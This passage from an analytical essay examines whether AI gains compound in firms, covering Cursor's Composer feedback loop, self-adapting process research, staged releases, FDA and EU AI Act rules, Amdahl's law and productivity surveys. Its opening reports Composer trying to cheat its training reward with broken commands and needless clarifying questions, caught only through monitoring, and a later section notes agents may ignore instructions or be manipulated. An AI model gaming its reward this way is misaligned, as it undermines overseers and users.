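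Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. They regard each attempted cheat as a bug report. Their argument is fair for broken commands, which annoy people at once, but weaker for clarifying questions, which look polite and are sometimes useful. Staff found that pattern only through monitoring. Nobody at Cursor has to approve each change to the weights, but people still maintain the reward and the tests, and without them the loop would have made Composer worse.

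Larger improvements still come from new models. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the company attributed the model's improvements to larger-scale training, better training environments and new learning methods. Longer time horizons could also lengthen the cycle by which agents learn from their users. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. This feedback will be clearer because it concerns a finished piece of work, but there will be less of it.

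This is close to closed-loop improvement for Cursor, but a firm that uses its editor gets unusually frequent updates from a supplier, while the firm's own rules for reviewing and releasing software don't change. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer that learn from a single organisation's work, which would bring the loop closer to the customer's own process.

### Spreading the best workers' methods

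A system can also improve work by learning once from the people who do it best. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, and the workers could use, edit or ignore them. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, labelled by whether they had gone well and whether they came from top performers.

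Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30%, while the best and most experienced worked slightly faster but at slightly lower quality. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Some of the gain persisted when the assistant was temporarily unavailable, which suggests that workers had learned from its suggestions.

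This is a large gain, and the model was much weaker than today's. But the gain came from closing the gap between the best workers and the rest, which can happen only once. After that, the assistant needs new solutions to learn from. If the best workers start to follow its suggestions too, their conversations will contain fewer new ideas for the next round of training. A firm that wanted the improvement to continue would have to give its best people time and a reason to keep finding better methods.

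### What a self-adapting process may change

In the customer-support study, a person decided on every reply. Researchers in business process management, which studies how organisations coordinate their work, have set out what it would take to hand more of the decisions to software. In *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Fournier and colleagues (2022) imagine software in which opportunities for improvement are "autonomously discovered, validated, and enabled on-the-fly".

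The running example is a company that transports perishable goods. When a sensor detects that a truck's cooling has failed, the system finds the nearest service station, reroutes the truck and decides whether to send a replacement. It does this within a frame, the set of goals and restrictions people have given it. The frame can be tight, prescribing every step, or loose, ruling out only certain outcomes, such as the goods getting too warm.

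The system may also revise its own frame, within limits that Dumas and colleagues want designers to set in advance. They call this meta-framing. For example, the transport system might be allowed to accept temperature deviations of up to 10% but have to notify a person about larger ones. A cautious firm could forbid all changes to the frame at first and relax the ban as it came to trust the system.

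Calvanese and colleagues, a group that includes Dumas, develop the idea for AI agents. They distinguish adaptation, which affects only the current case, such as rerouting one truck, from evolution, which changes how the process will run from then on, such as permanently removing a service station from the list because repairs there keep failing. An adaptation that works repeatedly becomes a candidate for a permanent change. Since a permanent change affects every later case, they require stronger evidence for it, including statistical checks that the pattern isn't noise and an analysis of whether the change causes the better result.

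Some limits work better when the agent can't get around them. In one example, employees and agents can create and pay purchase orders only through a central system that requires two people to approve each order. Even an agent that misunderstood this rule or had been manipulated by an attacker couldn't pay an invoice by itself. This is safer than putting the rule in the agent's instructions, which it may ignore under pressure to meet a target.

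Both texts are research agendas and describe few working systems. One of these, SmartPM, compares the expected state of a process with the actual one and plans a recovery when they differ. But its designers have to describe every task beforehand, including its conditions and effects. SmartPM also repairs individual cases instead of improving the process. The open problems Calvanese and colleagues list include when an agent should hand a decision back to a person, and how it can tell without human checks whether a modification has worked. They also ask who is liable if it hasn't.

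### Releasing a change and taking it back

Software companies already have methods for making frequent changes without great risk. The first is versioning, in which the firm keeps a copy of every version of the process and records which one handled each case. For an AI agent, a version has to include the model, the instructions, the stored notes and the tools, because a change in any of them can alter the result. An agent that writes notes after every case therefore becomes a new version each time, and the version in use soon differs slightly from the one that was tested. The firm can avoid this by collecting new notes separately and adding them in batches after a test.

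In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of cases, and gets more if the results are good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple rule of this kind for coding assistants, under which a retrained model goes into production only if its acceptance rate is higher than the old model's in an A/B test.

Releasing a change in stages helps most when feedback is slow. Consider a firm that handles 1,000 invoices a day, where a faulty change raises the error rate from 5% to 10%. If the firm learns of errors at once, it needs about 185 invoices processed by the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise over its usual rate. Those invoices will contain about nine extra errors, whether the new version handles all the firm's invoices or only a few. If the firm learns of errors only after 30 days, a full release causes 1,500 extra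 errors before the first results arrive, while a release to 5% of invoices causes 75. However, staging also means that good changes reach most customers later.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the new one does harm. It restores the software, but it can't take back a payment or an offensive letter. Dumas and colleagues also want systems to be able to retract decisions. In their example, a patient is waiting for surgery when a new laboratory result shows that the operation may be unnecessary. The system would have to identify which earlier decisions relied on the old result, stop the process before the operation, which can't be undone, and return the case to the point where doctors can reassess it.

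### Laws for systems that change

Regulators traditionally approve a product in a fixed form, which suits a system that keeps changing badly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an answer for medical devices that contain AI, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one. A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, explains:

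- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

For instance, the maker of a program that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, and promise to release a new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one on a fixed set of test images. A version that also looked for tumours would be outside such a plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. The FDA first published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

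The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for selecting job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to *Recital 128*, this covers changes that may affect whether the system complies with the law and changes to its purpose. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

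The Act also covers feedback loops. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of hiring software that is biased against one group and then learns from its own decisions. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally good and equally large, and each retraining multiplies the odds in favour of one of them by 1.2. After five retrainings, that group gets 71% of the jobs. The loop reinforces a mistake in the same way that advocates of self-improving processes hope theirs will reinforce improvements.

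At the end of 2026, these European rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending regulation published in July postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October, only one technical standard for high-risk systems was ready, the one on quality management. Lawyers also doubt that the exemption for learning systems is simple to apply. Hogan Lovells considers it unclear when a medical device that keeps learning needs a new assessment under the AI Act and the EU's rules for medical devices.

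Most business processes, such as matching invoices to orders, are not high-risk under the Act. Their owners can still copy the principle behind both these plans and meta-framing. A person approves a range of changes and a test once, and the system may then make any change within that range that passes the test.

### Where a loop can close now

Cursor's loop works because programmers quickly judge millions of suggestions, a bad suggestion does little harm, and the company can restore the old weights. Few processes in an ordinary firm have all these advantages, but parts of some processes do. A help desk could let software choose which article to show first or which team gets a request. A finance department could let software adjust the confidence threshold above which an agent processes an invoice without human review, as long as staff check a random sample. The fifth premise holds for settings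 like these.

A person has to decide whether to change the rules that matter most. A new refund policy may take months to affect customer loyalty, a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, and a change in hiring criteria affects people's lives and may soon need a legal assessment. An agent can propose such changes and prepare the evidence, but the pace of improvement often depends on how quickly the person decides.

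Suppose that a firm works on one change at a time. Staff take a week to devise each change, testing takes 15 days, and a committee that meets every 30 days must approve it. The firm makes about 12 changes a year. If AI devises each change in a minute, the firm still makes about 12, because each tested change waits longer for the next meeting. If the committee approves a range of changes in advance, the firm can make about 17 a year with human ideas and 24 with AI's. In this example, faster AI increases the number of changes only if the firm also changes how it approves them.

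Approval in advance works only for changes somebody can foresee. At Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard, it could have covered changes to the soldering machines' settings, but not the redesign of the circuit boards.

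## Whether gains add up across an organisation

If one step takes up 30% of a process's total time and AI makes that step ten times faster, the whole process runs only 1.37 times faster. The sixth premise of the claim about organisations is that such gains add up across the organisation. Whether they do depends largely on what happens to the steps that take up the other 70% of the time.

### One fast step in a slow process

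Let f be the share of a process's duration that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If AI does a step that takes 30% of the process's time, and does it 10 times faster, the whole process becomes 1/0.73, or 1.37, times faster. Even if AI did the step instantly, the process would be only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times faster. If the AI doubles in speed every year, it saves 15% of the original duration in the first year, another 7.5% in the second and less than 4% in the third, so after a few years the process hardly improves even though the AI is still improving exponentially.

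Speeding up one step can even slow the whole process down. Suppose contracts reach a legal department at random times, and the department can check an average of 50 a day. In the simplest queueing model, a contract spends an average of 1/(50 − a) days there, where a is the average number arriving each day. If 40 arrive a day, each spends an average of a tenth of a day there. If AI helps the sales staff write 49 a day, the average rises to a full day, and above 50 the queue grows without limit.

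Redesigning the process changes the calculation. Suppose a contract takes ten days, with three for drafting and seven for checks, and most of the checking time is spent waiting. The legal department then approves a set of standard clauses in advance, so only one contract in five needs an individual check. The table shows the average duration.

| | Staff draft the contract | AI drafts it ten times faster |
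|---|---|---|
| Lawyers check every contract | 10 days | 7.3 days |
| Lawyers check one in five | 4.4 days | 1.7 days |

The redesign alone makes the process 2.3 times faster, or 5.9 times faster when combined with AI. AI saves 2.7 days with or without the redesign, but that is most of the time the redesigned process would take without AI. The redesign also raises the maximum speed achievable with better AI from 1.43 to 7.1 times the original speed. The firm would have to change the process again to exceed that limit.

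### The productivity J-curve

Redesign usually costs money before it brings any in. Staff have to learn new procedures, and the firm may run the old process alongside the new one in case something breaks. Measured productivity can therefore fall after a firm adopts a new technology before rising above its old level. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, because the hours spent on reorganising count as input while the know-how they create doesn't count as output. But production itself can also get worse for a while.

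McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that production got worse when American manufacturers adopted AI. They worked with the US Census Bureau and used a 2021 survey of factories and a panel of about 55,000 firms covering 2012 to 2017. The AI was mostly machine vision, predictive maintenance and similar systems, since generative AI had not yet spread. About 23% of factories used AI in 2021.

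They estimated in three ways how productivity differs when a business's intensity of AI use is one standard deviation higher. Productivity here means output relative to all inputs, including labour and capital.

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Factories with similar technology, management and staff, 2021 | −1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Factories that used AI only because they had the expertise | about −44% |

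The 44% loss comes from a method that looks only at factories on the margin of adopting AI, about 3% of the sample. These factories were much less digitised than average, so their AI had less data to learn from. The estimate also assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks on this assumption and don't regard 44% as typical. The two smaller losses are better guides to the average business. They probably aren't explained by weak factories adopting AI in desperation, because *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier productivity doesn't predict who uses AI.

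During the adjustment, factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Many firms later recovered. Those that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. This comparison leaves out firms that failed in between, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The data also don't show when each firm adopted AI, so they can't show how long the dip lasts.

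Young firms and firms trying to enter new markets did best. Factories at least 25 years old suffered most of the losses. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older factories' loss to abandoning management practices after adopting AI, especially letting ordinary staff review performance figures and making sure staff knew the production targets. Staff-led improvement depends on these practices, so some old factories seem to have lost a working method of improvement before AI could replace it.

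### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of AI's effects on firms, found almost no effect so far. It surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, executives reported that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29%, and they expected it to add 1.4% over the next three years.

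The panel members' earlier forecasts of sales and employment were close to the actual results. But an executive can't observe what sales would have been without AI, and may well report a small gain as none. If AI had raised productivity by 0.5% at every firm that reported no effect, the true average would still be small, at about 0.7%.

Yotzov and colleagues also cite very different forecasts from two economists. One puts the gain in US productivity at no more than 0.66% over ten years, and the other at 1.5 percentage points a year. The executives' forecast works out at just under 0.5% a year. Estimates of the share of firms using AI also differ. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey put it at 18% in December 2025, whereas 78% of the American firms in the executive survey used some form of AI. Such surveys differ in their samples and wording.

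Surveys from later in 2026 show wider use without much sign of a larger effect:

- In May, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reported from a survey of 734 executives that adoption was widespread but shallow, and consisted mostly of subscriptions.
- In August, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.
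- Also in August, Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) described a study that found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind the gains, but their survey contains some evidence against a large later rise. In earlier waves of technology, firms invested heavily in equipment, whereas the typical firm now invests little beyond its subscriptions. The later rise in a J-curve comes from reorganisation, and a firm that has only bought subscriptions may not have started to reorganise. However, equipment spending is an imperfect measure of reorganisation, because much of that work is staff time.

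Approval processes can delay gains from AI. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 48% of 1,667 senior executives said AI agents acted across their workflows, but 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI. Some of those delays will have prevented expensive mistakes. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that executives told Axios in November that most companies had not yet worked out what to do after giving their workers AI tools.

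### An experiment with 515 startups

Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran the best experiment so far on working out what to do next. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises it. All 515 startups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The two groups therefore had the same tools but differed in how much they knew about where to use them.

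The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, especially in strategy and product development. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital. One startup built a system that classified opportunities, checked compliance and priced bids. The startup hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

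This is strong evidence that reorganisation matters, because the extra help was assigned at random. The revenue figure needs more caution, because the gains were concentrated among the most successful startups and a few of those can raise the average a lot. For example, if 250 firms each earned $10,000, an extra $2.25 million at one of them would make the average 1.9 times as high. The rise in completed tasks is a better guide to what an ordinary participant gained.

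Startups also have less to dismantle than established firms. Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* notes that only about half of the startups had launched a product. It describes how the bottleneck moves from writing code, which AI does almost instantly, to waiting for customers' reactions, so it makes sense to build and test several prototypes at once. A startup can change its routine this way within a week, but a bank with 30 years of procedures can't, and the older American factories had trouble even with less ambitious changes.

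Some of AI's effect may therefore come from new firms taking business from old ones. According to Antoine Buteau's *The rise of the AI-native firm*, a June 2026 analysis by Kim and Koning found that startups built around AI had 25% fewer employees and flatter structures than others. Surveys of existing firms miss this effect until the new firms are large enough to be sampled.

### Faster coding, less stable software

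Software teams adopted AI early and record nearly everything they do, so they are a good place to check whether speeding up one step speeds up the whole process. Besides writing code, teams have to review, test and release each change, and fix whatever it breaks. Trials with individual developers measure little of this other work.

DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals in 2025. Its report, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), found that teams using more AI released more software, but that their releases were less stable. RedMonk (2025) points out that, a year earlier, teams using more AI had released less software. Their releases were less stable in both years.

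Records from the tools that teams use show the same bottleneck. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to the code), while organisation-wide measures of delivery stayed flat. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, analysed more than 28 million automated build and test runs on the platform CircleCI and found that average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* identifies these as the top 5% and reports that the median team's activity on new features grew by 15%. Faros AI and CircleCI both sell tools for managing this work, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but their findings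 agree with DORA's survey.

7ynk3r's *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes a later DORA report that models the share of failed changes rising from 5% to 6%. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 115 as its failure rate rises by that much, its successful changes increase from 95 to about 108 and its failures from 5 to almost 7. If repairing a failure takes as much work as about seven successful changes, the extra repairs use up the whole gain.

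7ynk3r also cites much more alarming figures: incidents per pull request up 242%, and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. These can't both be true of the same teams over the same period unless their pull requests fell by more than half, which doesn't fit with the increase in coding work. The figures probably come from different samples. The modest rise in failures is easier to believe, and it is enough to explain why many organisations see little benefit.

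The top 5% of teams show that the bottleneck isn't inevitable. But we can't tell from these data whether AI made those teams fast or whether they were able to use it because they already had good tests and quick reviews.

### How Analog Devices improved its way into a layoff

An improvement programme's success can also cause it to stall. In 1987 Stata's chip company, Analog Devices, began a quality programme with targets based on Schneiderman's half-life rule. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1994) uses interviews, company data and a simulation to reconstruct what followed.

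| Measure | At the start | July 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in shipped products, per million | 500 | 50 |
| Orders delivered on time | 70% | 96% |
| Chips that worked | 26% | 51% |
| Time to manufacture | 15 weeks | 8 weeks |

Over roughly the same period, the share price fell from $24 to about $6. In 1990 the company cut its worldwide workforce by nearly 12%, the first layoffs in its history. A recession contributed, but Analog did worse than the rest of its industry.

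The trouble began because parts of the company improved at different speeds. Problems on the factory floor had half-lives of months, while those in product development, which involved many departments, had half-lives of years. Managers also gave most of their support to areas that showed quick results. The factories could soon make about twice as many chips, but the company had too few new products to sell. Competitors were improving their quality too, so better chips didn't win it much extra business.

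Analog's pricing made this worse, because the company set prices by adding a fixed percentage to production costs. Between 1985 and 1989, production costs per chip fell by 16% and prices by 17%, but overheads such as research and sales fell by only 9%. A chip that had sold for $100, with $47 of production costs, $40 of overheads and $13 of profit, would then sell for $83, with $39.50 of production costs, $36.40 of overheads and about $7 of profit. Customers got most of the benefit, and the profit per chip fell by 45%.

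The layoffs then damaged the programme. The number of improvement teams had been growing steadily until then, but afterwards, Schneiderman recalled, "People didn't want to improve so much that their job would be eliminated." On-time deliveries had slipped back to 89% by mid-1992. Hewlett-Packard, a major customer, ranked Analog first among its suppliers in 1989 but later placed it second on a list of its ten worst.

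Sterman and colleagues' simulation suggests that Analog was still better off with its improvement programme. Without the programme, the simulated company's revenue in 1991 was more than 80% lower than with it, because competitors kept improving. The real company recovered by 1993, with a second wave of improvement that concentrated on product development. The simulation depends on assumptions about competitors and morale, but the company's own figures support the explanation of the fall in profits.

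AI could cause the same imbalance more quickly. It speeds up the steps whose results are easy to check, and competitors can rent the same models. A firm that uses AI agents to double its support desk's capacity gains little if it has no additional customers to support. Staff who expect to lose their jobs also have little reason to say which of their tasks an agent could do.

### Linear gains or a delayed rise

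If AI supports only single tasks, as the International Institute for Analytics essay argued, each gain needs its own project, and a firm that completes the same number of similar projects every year improves by about the same amount every year. Several of the essay's other reasons for expecting linear gains have weakened since about 2019. Firms used to need large amounts of their own data and scarce specialists for each application, but a general model can now handle many tasks with written instructions. The argument about projects still applies wherever firms add AI to existing processes one step at a time.

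The reply is that today's figures include the costs of reorganisation but not yet its benefits. Suppose each project lowers a firm's productivity by 0.2% in its first year and keeps it 0.1% above the original level after that. The table compares a firm that starts one project a year with one that doubles its number of new projects each year and stops after the fourth year.

| Year | One new project a year | 1, 2, 4 and 8 new projects, then none |
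|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 2 | −0.1% | −0.3% |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5% |
| 4 | +0.1% | −0.9% |
| 5 | +0.2% | +1.5% |

After its initial dip, the first firm improves linearly. The second looks worse every year until it stops expanding, then overtakes the first by a wide margin. So a large gain can still follow weak results during a rapid expansion of AI, but it isn't guaranteed, because projects that never produce a gain would show the same results for the first four years.

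Some evidence favours the reply. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures firms' investment in AI by the number of staff with AI skills, and finds that it was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before. It attributes the gains to firm-specific know-how that staff build up by doing the work. The recovery in American manufacturing also fits the reply. But a delayed rise is different from exponential growth. In the table, the second firm's productivity jumps once and then stays level.

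The sixth premise currently holds for some startups and probably for a small minority of software teams. At most established firms, the measured gains are too small to show whether they add up.

Babina's result might mean that investments in AI take years to pay off, or that AI has only recently become good enough to be worth buying. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing, in the same year, firms that reorganised early with firms that reorganised late. The early firms should be well ahead if investments take years to pay off, but both groups should start to gain at about the same time if the technology has only recently become good enough. The comparison would have to include firms that failed.

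The executive survey is a simpler check, since Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat it twice a year. For the three years to the end of 2028, executives should report another gain of about 0.3% if gains are linear, or 1.4% if their own forecast is right. The average could also rise just because more firms adopt AI, so the firms that already used it in 2025 are the most informative group. If improvement compounds, their yearly gains would keep growing even when they don't spend more or start more projects.

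Researchers could test the effect of redesign by randomly giving established firms AI tools, help with reorganisation, both or neither, and following them for several years. In the contract example, the combination is far better than either change alone. A firm can run a smaller test itself by recording when each case enters and leaves every step. If cases spend a growing share of their time waiting for people, a better model will make little difference until the firm changes the steps where they wait.
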